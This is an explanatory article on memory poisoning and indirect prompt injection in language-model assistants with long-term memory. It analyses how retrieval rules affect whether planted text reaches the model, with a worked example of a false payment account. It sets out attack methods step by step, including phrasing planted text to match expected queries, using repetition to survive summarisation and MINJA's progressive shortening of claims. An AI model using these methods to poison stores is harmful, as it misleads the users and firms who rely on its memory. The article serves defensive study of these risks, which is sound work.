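# How Retrieval Criteria Affect Injection Risk in Language Models with Memory

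## How a language model with memory stores and selects what it remembers

A large language model answers from its prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any accompanying documents. Nothing passes from one conversation to the next unless other software carries it over. Long-term memory software does this by saving pieces of text from past sessions in a memory store and copying some of them into later prompts. The model's weights don't change. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* that memory changes a model's behaviour through what the system retrieves.

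After a few months, a memory store holds far more than any one question needs, so the system has to select texts using rules called retrieval criteria. One criterion may select texts by owner, another by meaning, age or the channel they came through. The criteria affect the assistant's usefulness. They also affect its security, because some saved texts come from web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote. Once an attacker gets a text into the store, the retrieval criteria determine whether it reaches the model.

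Ana, a hypothetical user of an assistant with memory, handles payments at a small firm. A month ago she told the assistant which account pays a supplier called Norgate. Two days ago the assistant read a web page for her where someone had planted a false answer about which account pays Norgate, and the memory system saved that answer under her name. Today she asks the assistant which account pays Norgate.

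### Writing and storing

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with memory using two equations, one for saving and one for answering. M is the memory store, and U is the input to a session, which consists of the user's question and any attached material, such as a document or a web page. A writing function W selects what to save.

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

The new store M′ is the old store M plus the output of W. W processes all of U, including attached material, so a sentence from a web page can be stored alongside Ana's own statements. W also takes M as an input because many systems check their existing memories before adding new ones.

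Mem0, a memory product that developers place between their application and the model, follows this pattern closely. When new messages arrive, it looks up related memories, has a language model extract preferences, decisions and other lasting facts, drops duplicates, and saves the rest with identifiers such as the user's ID. By default it keeps the extracted facts, not the transcript. Each saved text, together with its metadata (owner, time, entities, source), is a memory item. The union sign in the equation also fits, because Mem0's *Add Memories* describes a pipeline that only adds facts and never overwrites old ones.

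Other products differ from the equation on this point. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service that gives every extracted fact a topic key. A newer fact supersedes an older one with the same key, so the old version stays in the history but recall returns the latest. A store that only adds would keep both Ana's statement and the false one, and the retrieval criteria would have to separate them. Under supersession, if both statements received the same topic key, the false one would displace the true one before she asked anything.

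Who does the writing also varies. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish systems in which the model itself calls a memory tool, as in ChatGPT, from systems in which a separate manager model watches the conversation and extracts what to keep. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, look instead at what sets off a write, and they find four channels:

- an explicit instruction to save something;
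- a standing policy in the system prompt, for instance to store whatever seems important;
- compaction, where the system summarises a long history because the prompt is full or the session is ending;
- the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure.

The instruction fixes the wording only in the first case. In the other three, the model judges what to keep and phrases it, so the stored item is usually a paraphrase. Outside text can enter the store in any of the four cases, and it need not look like an attack. A false account number, stated plainly, satisfies a policy of saving important facts just as well as a true one does.

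A system can also change items after writing them. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, include indexing, compression, merging and eviction in the storage phase, and they warn that a poisoned entry may gain retrieval priority if the system distils it into a general lesson. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this stage between formation and retrieval the evolution of memory.

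### Selecting what returns to the prompt

The second equation of Pulipaka and colleagues covers the later session.

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input, here Ana's question. The retrieval function R takes the question and the store and returns some of the stored items. The language model G then produces the answer y from the question and those items. G doesn't see the rest of the store, so if R leaves out Ana's statement, G answers without it.

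Systems differ in when they retrieve memories. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, the system writes to memory once after each session and reads from it once before the next, so retrieval can use only the user's request for the new task. With Mem0, the developer's application searches memory before each request to the model, then chooses which results to include.

The most common form of R compares meanings. In what Jiang and colleagues call the simplest and most widely used design, the system treats memories as independent texts, represents each by an embedding, and returns those nearest to the question. An embedding is a list of numbers that a dedicated model computes from a text so that related texts get similar lists. The smaller of the two models that OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* recommends produces lists of 1,536 numbers by default. Systems generally compare two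 lists a and b using cosine similarity.

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the lists, so dividing by it leaves only their directions to affect the score. Two lists that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point opposite ways score −1. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but the calculation is the same as for lists of two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

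The system ranks the stored items by similarity and retrieves the first k, a rule known as top-k. If the store holds nothing relevant, top-k still returns the k least irrelevant items. A threshold removes some of these by setting a minimum similarity score.

An eligibility filter admits or excludes an item whatever its score. The usual example is a match on user identity. Mem0's *Search Memory* advises developers to filter every search by user so that memories from different people do not mix. Ranking is less strict, because a low-ranked item can still be retrieved when k is large or its competitors are weak.

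Mem0's search, for example, combines several of these rules. According to its *Search Memories* reference page, it returns 10 items by default, and requires a semantic score of at least 0.1 and at least one identifier for a user, agent, application or session. It gives each item a single score between 0 and 1 based on similarity of meaning, matching keywords, and links to entities named in the question.

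Some systems don't use similarity to select memories. A separate language model can pick the relevant ones instead. Or the system can put every memory in the prompt, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does. In that case R returns all of M′, so retrieval criteria don't affect which memories the model receives.

### Prompt injection by way of memory

A prompt injection is an attack in which text in the prompt overrides the developer's instructions to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides these attacks by who controls the text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a resource, such as a web page or document, that the system reads while working for someone else. Ana is exposed to the indirect kind when she asks an assistant to read a page.

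Without memory, the attack lasts only as long as the page stays in the prompt. Dash and colleagues point out that an ordinary injection must be present each time it is to work, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The poisoned memory can then return in any number of sessions after the page is gone, with no further effort from the attacker.

A successful write does not guarantee a successful attack, however. The system must save the text, a later search must return it, and the model must act on it. That makes the attack surface a product of three probabilities, where the upright bar means "given that":

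P(attack succeeds) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

Retrieval criteria control the second factor. If they reduce it to zero for a given item, the attack fails regardless of the other two. Halving it halves the risk, provided the other two stay the same.

The first factor depends on the writing function, and the third depends on the model and on how the application presents retrieved text to it. Zep, another maker of memory software, tells developers in *Searching the Graph* not to put retrieved memory in a system or developer message, because that memory can contain text from third parties. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences along the same lines, into those that act before a write, on what a search returns, or just before a memory affects a decision.

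The second factor covers a single later session, but a poisoned memory usually has many chances to be retrieved. Suppose an item has a 5% chance of being retrieved in any one session and the sessions are independent. Over twenty sessions, the chance that it is retrieved at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Assuming independence is generous, because a person's questions tend to cluster around the same subjects. Still, a small chance of retrieval per session can become a large one over the life of a store.

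Pulipaka and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if all three stages succeed, then average the results over documents, attacker's goals and later questions. This average generally differs from the product of the stages' separate average success rates. For example, suppose one planted text has a 90% chance of being written to memory and a 10% chance of being retrieved once written, while a second has a 10% chance of being written and a 90% chance of being retrieved once written. Each stage's success rate averages 50% over the two texts, which suggests a joint rate of 25%, but each text has only a 9% chance of passing both stages. The correct calculation multiplies the 50% chance of being written by the share of written texts that are later retrieved, which is 18%, to give 9%.

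Real attacks show this kind of dependence between writing and retrieval. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four published attacks against four memory mechanisms, with 100 test cases. Tuning the planted text so that later searches would find it helped retrieval but reduced the share that survived writing from 59.4% to 47.3%. The retrieval rate was 93.1% for original text placed directly in the store and 77.9% for the memory writer's version. The writer's paraphrase had removed some of the cues that tied the text to the expected question.

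A test that inserts poisoned items directly into the store will tend to overestimate how often they are retrieved in practice. Lin and colleagues similarly note that the third factor, the rate at which a model acts on memories it has already received, does not measure how often an attack succeeds from end to end. The dependence between stages gives defenders some protection, but they can't rely on it. Zang and colleagues then built an attack that optimises the text for all three stages together, and it changed the agent's behaviour in a share of attempts 19.1 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method.

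### Five memories about Norgate

Suppose the store contains five items when Ana asks her question. The similarities are illustrative figures for how closely each item matches her question.

| Item | Content | Owner | Channel | Similarity | Age in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The true answer | Ana | Ana told the assistant | 0.62 | 720 |
| B | A false answer, planted by an attacker | Ana | Web page | 0.81 | 48 |
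| C | A harmless fact about Norgate | Ana | Web page | 0.48 | 240 |
| D | A note about Norgate | Another user | That user told the assistant | 0.70 | 120 |
| E | A remark about a hobby | Ana | Ana told the assistant | 0.12 | 1 |

B has the highest similarity because an attacker who expects the question can write a sentence that resembles it. Ana mentioned the account in passing, without thinking about how anyone would later search for it.

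Each criterion, applied alone to all five items, gives the following result.

| Criterion used alone | Items selected | True answer (A) returns | Planted answer (B) returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection: every item enters the prompt | A, B, C, D, E | Yes | Yes |
| Owner is Ana | A, B, C, E | Yes | Yes |
| Item mentions Norgate | A, B, C, D | Yes | Yes |
| Most similar item (k = 1) | B | No | Yes |
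| Three most similar items (k = 3) | B, D, A | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | A, B, D | Yes | Yes |
| Newest item | E | No | No |
| Three newest items | E, B, D | No | Yes |
| Source label shows that a user said it | A, D, E | Yes | No |

The owner filter correctly removes D, since another person's note should not be in Ana's prompt, but it keeps B because the system saved B under her name. Matching on the word "Norgate" removes only the hobby. Selecting by recency is worst for Ana because her true statement is the oldest item in the store. Even with three places available, her statement is left out and the planted answer is included.

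Only the rule in the last row returns A without B. It relies on a source label, which is metadata that records how an item arrived, so it depends on the memory writer having correctly recorded "web page" at the time. C also came from the web, so if Ana's next question were about the fact in C, the rule would withhold the only item that could answer it.

In practice, systems combine these criteria, but an ordinary combination does not protect Ana. If the system filters by owner, ranks by similarity and admits one item, the model receives only B. If it admits two, the model receives B and A, which contradict each other. Using the table's figures as semantic scores, Mem0's default settings (at most ten items, with a minimum score of 0.1) return all four items under her name, including the hobby at 0.12. The prompt then contains both the true answer and the false one, and the outcome depends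 on the third factor, which of the two the model acts on.

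## What each selection rule reads, and why none of it reveals malice

In the Norgate example, only the rule that used the source label returned Ana's true answer (A) without the planted one (B). The other rules relied on values that the attacker supplied or that A and B shared. So before comparing criteria, it helps to know where each one gets its inputs and who can set them.

### Who controls the inputs

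| Input | Criteria that use it | Who sets it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the item | Similarity, keyword match | The outsider, subject to the memory writer's paraphrase | Phrase the text like the expected question |
| Entity names | Entity match, graph links | Extraction software, from the wording | Name the entity |
| Time of writing | Recency | The system's clock | Influence when a write happens |
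| Importance rating | Importance ranking | Usually a language model that reads the text | Repeat a claim or make it look consequential |
| User identity | Owner filter | The application, from the login | Nothing directly, but text from a page that Ana's assistant reads gets Ana's identity |
| Source label | Source filter or weighting | The system, from the channel | Nothing directly, but the text may reach the store through a more trusted channel |

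An outsider has the most control over the first two inputs. One sentence that names Norgate and resembles Ana's question can raise the similarity, keyword and entity scores together.

Time and importance are harder for an attacker to set, but Dash and colleagues describe a way to influence each. A full prompt triggers a summary, so a long enough document can cause a memory write while its own text is still in the prompt. In Hermes, one of the two agents they tested, the threshold is only 2,200 characters. The summarizing model also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim repeated several times in different words is more likely to stay in the summary.

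The system sets the last two inputs. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes that the system should always take an item's origin from the channel, never from the content. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, describes a memory layer in which a program can give its writes a lower trust level than its own, but not a higher one. Even a correct label records only how an item arrived, so the web page may be right and Ana may have misremembered. Louck points out that a label can also be wrong, because the web origin is lost if the assistant rewrites a page in its own words and files the result as its own note.

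### Why a relevance score can't detect a lie

A ranking score or a filter is a function of the question q, the item's text t and its metadata z.

score = f(q, t, z)

Suppose that last week Ana's firm really did change the account that pays Norgate, and that the web page reported the change correctly. B is then true, but its wording, owner, date and channel are the same as in the original example, as is Ana's question, and f returns the same number. Any rule that rejects B in the original example must also reject it here, where it is the answer she needs. Adding the rest of the store as an input doesn't help, because the store is the same too. The argument holds however complicated f is, because its inputs include neither the truth of the text nor the intention of its author.

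No rule can therefore separate planted text from harmless text perfectly, but some rules can still do better than others. If most planted text arrives through web pages, the source label is some evidence of malice, and a rule that uses it can do better on average than one that ignores it. Selecting by similarity can be worse than selecting at random, because attackers write their text to resemble the queries they expect.

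To check a related claim, Louck modelled a small memory system, with three slots and at most two sessions, and had a program enumerate every state it could reach. Any rule that decided by content, or by a record of what the text was derived from that paraphrasing could erase, let untrusted text cause a consequential action such as a payment. In the counterexample, the system saves the text, paraphrases it and acts on it. The result doesn't cover wrong answers that lead to no such action.

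Embeddings mostly capture topic, which a statement and its denial share. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity leaves out negation. But in *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) found that every embedding model they tested placed correct completions significantly closer to the question than incorrect ones. They attribute the gap mainly to surface similarity, and found that rephrasing easily disrupts the models' results. Knowledge of public facts also wouldn't help a model check a claim about a small firm's payment arrangements.

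True memories can also do harm. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines A(m, x) as 1 if a memory m is fit to influence the answer to a question x, and 0 otherwise. Retrieval fails when a memory with A(m, x) = 0 ranks high enough to enter the prompt.

rank(m) ≤ k and A(m, x) = 0

Whether a memory is fit to use depends on the request it is paired with. A note that a user is impatient may be useful in casual conversation, but harmful if it leads an agent to relax the safety settings of a work tool. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding memory raised the average rate of such tool errors from 5.1% to over 50%, with no attacker involved. They trained a small network to judge each pair of memory and request, which helps when the mismatch is visible, but B fits Ana's question very well.

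### Harm that no single item contains

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark of 1,227 attacks, many of which spread the harm over several records or delay it. (An unrelated attack published the same year has the same name.) The attacks target a stored fact (277 cases), instruction (132), preference (661) or task state (157). They arrive through user input (481), a tool's output (513) or a message from another agent (233). The benchmark has three levels:

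- L1 is a single harmful record (353 cases), such as a false notice that a service has moved to a new address.
- L2 is a set of records that do harm only together (253 cases). For example, the attacker mentions on separate occasions that there are two environments for releasing software, that the newer one is faster, and what its address is. The address belongs to the attacker.
- L3 is a dormant record (621 cases), such as an instruction to copy an outsider into a report that the assistant prepares only at the end of each month.

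One of the defences they tested, a consistency check, compares each new record with trusted ones before storage and computes a risk.

risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

Here a is the overlap in wording with a trusted record, from 0 to 1, s is 1 if the two records give conflicting addresses or similar identifiers, and u is 1 if the new record uses words that signal a change, such as "replace". The check rejects any record that scores above 0.58. A record that announces a replacement for a known address scores 0.55 from s and u alone, so the check rejects it if there is even a small overlap in wording. A fragment that conflicts with no identifier and announces no change scores at most 0.45, so the check always admits it.

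The next table gives the percentage of attacks that changed the answer to the attacker's target, averaged over ten models. The system retrieved three records per question.

| Defence | L1 | L2 | L3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Language model as judge before storage | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
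| Weighting by source at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and source weighting | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check prevents about 90% of the L1 attacks that would otherwise succeed, but only 56% at L2 and 64% at L3. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, since a filter that acts before storage has no information about which records will later appear together or what question will activate them. But the judge cuts successful L3 attacks by three-quarters, slightly more than it cuts L1 attacks. Some dormant records evidently look suspicious when the system writes them, perhaps because an instruction to copy in an outsider looks odd regardless of the date.

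Source weighting shows the opposite pattern, barely affecting L1 but cutting L2 by two-thirds. It multiplies a record's relevance by 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool output and 0.3 for messages from other agents. An L2 attack needs its fragments to reach the prompt together, so pushing one out of the top three is probably enough to break it.

Gao and colleagues also traced where attacks stopped when a defence acted before storage. At L2, the system admitted all the fragments but failed to retrieve them together in 38.6% of cases. When it did retrieve them together, they influenced the answer 83.6% of the time. At L3, 47.2% of all attacks passed storage and retrieval and influenced the answer, compared with 25.8% at L1.

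To test whether the fragments worked together, the researchers deleted some from the prompt and asked the question again. Deleting a pair lowered the answer's match with the attacker's target by 0.478 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effects of deleting each fragment on its own add up to 0.654. This sum is larger because losing either fragment can disable the same attack.

The consistency check may work less well outside the benchmark, which writes clean background records straight into memory and treats them as trusted. A store in use has no guaranteed clean start. The check also has trouble with legitimate changes, which replace old addresses just as attacks do. A rule that rejected every update cut successful attacks to 3.7%, but accuracy was 2.2% in a separate test where the answer depended on a legitimate update.

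This kind of harm doesn't require an attacker. In Lin and colleagues' MemForm experiments, changing which experiences a system kept, or the order in which it consolidated them, could alter its later behaviour even when every experience was valid.

### What injection detectors catch

Detectors built for ordinary prompt injection also work from the text. Dash and colleagues tested four of them as part of a wider study of how outside text gets into memory. They trace the four write channels described earlier to nine weaknesses. Two lie in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from. Two lie in the prompts, which give vague policies for saving and ask for summaries without distinguishing trusted from untrusted text. The other five lie in the surrounding system:

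- nothing checks a write before storage;
- all sources share one prompt;
- outsiders can trigger a summary;
- nothing checks a new procedure before the agent saves it;
- some agents keep refining a poisoned procedure as long as it runs without errors.

The MPBench benchmark contains 3,240 attacks in six classes and 2,997 harmless examples. Three classes leave a strong signal in the text: commands to save something, commands that take effect when the user says yes, and repetition aimed at the summariser. The other three leave a weak signal. They use fabricated facts, fabricated records of past success, and tasks that lead the agent to save a harmful step as part of a procedure.

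The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught and the percentage of harmless examples it flagged by mistake. "Adapted" means the researchers had retrained or adjusted the detector for memory poisoning.

| Detector | Strong signal | Weak signal | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
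| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| PIGuard, adapted | 48.3 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| CommandSans, adapted | 72.8 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5 | 42.3 | 2.7 |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, is the best of the unmodified detectors, but it misses more than half of the weak-signal attacks. The three adapted detectors all score between 42% and 47% on those attacks, even though their designs are very different.

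That is still well above zero, probably because the attacks in MPBench have goals such as stealing credentials or bypassing a login check, which can leave traces in the text. Karunanidhi tested plain false statements about ordinary matters, with no instruction and no suspicious destination, and a screening pipeline that caught most indirect injections refused 0 of 360. He argues that a screener would need the correct answer to the question to recognise such a statement as false, and with that answer it would not need the memory.

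The agent's design made a large difference. With the same underlying model, OpenClaw stored 8.3% of the fabricated facts and Hermes stored 64.5%. Once stored, the facts changed later behaviour in 5.9% of cases in OpenClaw and 42.1% in Hermes. Dash and colleagues call this second measure retrieval success, but it covers both retrieving the memory and acting on it. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves only when the model calls a search tool. Because the agents differ in both saving and retrieval, the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to retrieval.

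### Could a language model choose the memories?

One objection is that these rules are crude, and that a capable language model could read the candidate memories and leave out the malicious ones. The model would have more information than a similarity score provides. It could detect a command addressed to the assistant, or a private medical note among the results for a work email. It would also have a better chance of recognising an L2 or L3 attack than the judge in Gao and colleagues' benchmark, because it would have the user's question and could compare the candidates. The judge receives one new record, its source label and a shortened summary of the store.

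The model could also notice that A and B contradict each other, if both are among the candidates. Even a simple score can help with that. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) presents one that finds contradicting passages in a large collection, and its learned values turned out to act as fingerprints of the numbers in a sentence. But knowing that two account numbers conflict doesn't reveal which one is wrong. To decide, the model would have to know which account pays Norgate or use some other criterion. Preferring the newer memory favours B. Preferring the majority gives the attacker a reason to plant more copies, a weakness that *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) identifies in defences that look for unusual entries. Preferring what Ana said herself gives the right answer here, but it relies on the source label, which a simple filter can use just as well.

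There may also be no contradiction for the model to notice. If Ana had never mentioned the account, B would be the only answer in the store. The model can't rely on B's style to reveal that it is malicious, either. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that when an assistant summarises a poisoned page, the stored text is a genuine summary by the assistant, and without a record of its origin it looks like any other.

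*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models separate true claims from false ones in a similar setting. Teams of six agents proposed claims for a shared memory, and a judge decided which to admit based on the claim, its cited evidence and the beliefs already in the store. The scenarios were fictional, so the judge couldn't rely on general knowledge, much as it couldn't with Ana's payments. Claude Opus 5 admitted 47.3% of the false claims and 43.5% of the true ones. Llama-3.1-8B admitted 32.5% and 32.3%, and two other models admitted nearly everything. The stricter judges reduced the damage, but by admitting fewer claims of both kinds. The study tested only what enters a store, and the claims were not attacks tuned to fool a judge. Tests against actual attacks in *MAFIA* (2026) and *MemMorph*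 (2026) also found that model-based checks either flagged many harmless memories or let many attacks through.

A rule based on the declared type of source did better in Li and colleagues' study. With three of the four models, it admitted true claims about three times as often as false ones, but it lost that advantage when a false claim carried an authoritative label.

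## Limiting retrieval by user identity

A rule about identity settles whose memories are eligible before the system compares their content with the question. Lin and colleagues name the requirement principal-scoped retrieval, a principal being any person or program that makes a request. For every question q, principal π and store M, it demands:

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

scope(m) is the set of principals who may currently read item m, so everything R returns must come from items the person asking may read. In the Norgate example, Ana is in the scope of A, B, C and E, while D's scope contains only the user who wrote it. The condition doesn't require an item to be true or its words to have come from the person under whose name the system saved it.

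### Where a system enforces ownership

The most direct way to limit retrieval by user identity is to give each user a separate store. *RedMem-Store* (2026) compares this with a shared store for a service that keeps memories for 400 million users. With separate stores, a query searches only the user's own collection and needs no owner filter, but every collection has its own indexes, log and configuration, which creates a large overhead at that scale. With a shared store, all users' memories are interleaved in one collection, and each query includes a filter on the user's ID.

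Some databases offer a compromise. Qdrant can group each user's items together and build a separate search index for each user. Milvus assigns users to a fixed number of partitions, so several users share each one and queries must still filter by user.

With separate stores, memories can mix only if the application sends a query to the wrong store, whereas with a pooled store, a single query without the filter searches everyone's memories. Developers can reduce that risk by having the database, rather than the application, add the ownership condition to every query. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, cites a test in which this kind of row-level security cut leaks between tenants (customers whose data must stay apart) from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so the stronger reason to use it is that developers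 can't forget to add the condition. More complex filters don't necessarily work better. In another test the survey cites, an AI-driven filter that inferred users' roles scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that accounts for both wrongly admitted and wrongly excluded items, while a simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mem0's four identifiers as metadata filters over one physical store. Each identifier divides Ana's memories differently.

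| Identifier | Groups memories by | Effect on the planted answer (B) |
|---|---|---|
| user_id | Person | B stays, because the system saved it under Ana's name |
| agent_id | Assistant | B drops out if a different assistant read the web page |
| app_id | Application | B drops out if Ana opened the page in a different application |
| run_id | Session or task | B drops out, along with every other memory from earlier sessions |

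Filtering by session removes B, but it also removes Ana's true answer, which defeats the purpose of long-term memory. Filtering by agent is more promising. If Ana's firm used one assistant to browse and another to make payments, and each searched only its own memories, B would stay with the browsing assistant. However, the payments assistant would also lose item C, the harmless fact from the web. And because Mem0 accepts a search with any one of the identifiers, a search by agent alone is valid even though it names no person, so a developer who wants to limit retrieval by both user and agent has to specify both.

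A boundary between agents holds only if the system enforces it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. The paper warns that plain semantic search is especially prone to such leaks because it determines which items are eligible largely by similarity rather than by an explicit policy.

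A system can also check ownership after retrieval by comparing each item's owner with the person asking. In a group conversation, that check has to cover everyone who will read the answer. The rule in *Authorization Before Context* (2026) admits an item only if every current viewer belongs to the audience recorded with it, and withholds the item when anyone's identity is unclear.

### Filtering before ranking and after it

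A working owner filter keeps other users' items out of the prompt whether it runs before or after ranking, but the order affects which of Ana's own memories get in. Suppose the system admits two items. If it filters first, it ranks A, B, C and E and selects B (0.81) and A (0.62). If it ranks first, it selects B and D from all five items, and the filter then removes D. The model receives only B, the planted answer, because A, Ana's true answer, ranked third and was cut before the filter ran.

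Systems that filter afterwards usually fetch some spare candidates to compensate. Let k be the number of items wanted, α the multiple that the system fetches, and h the share of fetched candidates that the filter will remove. The number left is αk(1 − h), which falls short of k when:

h > 1 − 1/α

A system that needs k items can fetch αk candidates and then remove those that belong to other people. It returns too few if other people own more than (α − 1)k of the candidates, a condition that *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives for a related filter that hides newly added texts. With k = 10 and α = 5, the system fetches 50 candidates and returns too few if other people own more than 40 of them. This can easily happen in a pooled store. If 1,000 users write equally often about the same subjects, about 99.9% of the candidates for any question belong to someone else, and the system would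 have to fetch about 1,000 times as many items as it needs.

Filtering after a search can miss nearly all the eligible passages. *flexvec* (2026) describes a case in which an agent searched 240,000 passages for a topic but wanted only one type of message, which made 3,961 passages eligible. The search picked the 200 most similar passages of any type and then applied the filter, which left one. The search never scored the other 3,960 eligible passages, and the agent got no warning. *Securing the Agent* (2026) measured the same effect with an ownership filter. Without the filter, 52% of queries returned another tenant's text, in a test whose artificial embeddings made tenants' texts nearly identical. Filtering after the search reduced that to zero at every collection size, but the share of relevant items found in the top five fell from 100% with 100 passages to 0.2% with 50,000. Databases that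 apply the filter inside the search avoid this trade-off between blocking other tenants' text and finding relevant items.

This is a security problem as well as a nuisance. An attacker with an account in a pooled store could save dozens of notes that closely resemble the question they expect from Ana. An owner check after ranking would discard them all, but only after they had filled the candidate places and crowded out A. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* tests a comparable worst case, with hidden items built from knowledge of the queries. Filtering by owner before ranking prevents this attack, because the attacker's notes never compete with Ana's.

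When a system filters inside the search, it may apply outdated permissions because the index can lag behind them. If Ana's manager withdraws her access to a shared note, the search may keep returning it to her until the index is updated. A check after the search can use the current permissions directly. A careful system filters during the search to keep the candidate list full, then checks current permissions for the few items it is about to use.

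### MINJA: planting records for other users

Some systems pool memories across users because a record of how the agent solved one person's task can help with another's. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can attack such a store. The attack, MINJA, assumes that the attacker can only type questions and read the answers, and can't edit the store or alter anyone else's questions.

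Each record in the store pairs a past question with the agent's reasoning. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the records with the most similar questions and shows them to the model as worked examples. The attacker wants every question about one patient to produce data on another, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and appends a claim that redirects the agent to the second.
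2. The agent follows the claim, writes the redirection into its own reasoning, and saves question and reasoning together.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The records already saved now act as examples, so the agent still writes out the redirection.
4. After several rounds the claim has gone. The store holds a question that looks ordinary, paired with reasoning that still redirects.

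The shortening matters because the system retrieves records by comparing their questions with the user's. A record whose question contains a long, odd claim would poorly match what a real clinician types. Without the claim, the questions match closely, and the model copies the reasoning from the retrieved example.

Dong and colleagues tested this on RAP (an online shopping agent), EHRAgent (which writes code to query medical records), and a question-answering agent they built. They used nine pairs of victim and substitute for each row of the table. Injection success is the share of the attacker's questions that produced the intended reasoning. Attack success is the share of later questions about the victim that produced that reasoning, so it depends on both retrieval and whether the model acts on what it receives.

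| Agent and model | Data | Injection success (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III patient records | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU medication records | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop products | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop products | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU exam questions | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU exam questions | 100.0 | 68.9 |

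The averages of 98.2% and 76.8% both depend on Dong and colleagues' stated assumption that a single memory bank serves all users. Under an owner filter, the attacker's records carry the attacker's identity, so the system never retrieves them for anyone else. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker can get around isolation by hijacking an account. That is possible, but it is a different attack that requires a stolen login for each victim, whereas in a shared store one free account is enough to reach everyone.

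The memory stores were also nearly empty. EHRAgent started with four records and the other agents with none. Other users asked 30 to 50 questions during the attack, but none concerned the victim, so almost no other records about the victim could be retrieved in place of the planted ones.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical-records agent to test how competition from legitimate memories affects the attack's success rate. They first used an empty memory store, then one with six legitimate memories, two of them about the victim.

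| Store and number of records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty store, 3 retrieved | 62 | 52.9 |
| Six earlier memories, 3 retrieved | 6.7 | 0 |
| Six earlier memories, 5 retrieved | 20 | 13.3 |
| Six earlier memories, 10 retrieved | 38 | 27.3 |

Six legitimate records cut successful attacks by about nine-tenths with one model and stopped them with the other. With GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate records pushed the planted ones out of the top three. Doubling the attacker's questions from two to four, the number used in the last two rows, made no significant difference. With six legitimate records and four planted ones, a retrieval limit of ten can return the whole store. The bottom row therefore shows roughly what happens without selection, and even then most attacks failed.

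Sunil and colleagues, who also tested a trust-scoring defence, expect an attack to be much harder in a hospital with millions of records. Their evidence for this is thin because they used only one pair of patients and their system compared questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Any leftover wording in a planted question makes it less similar to a user's question by edit distance, but may matter less when a system compares embeddings.

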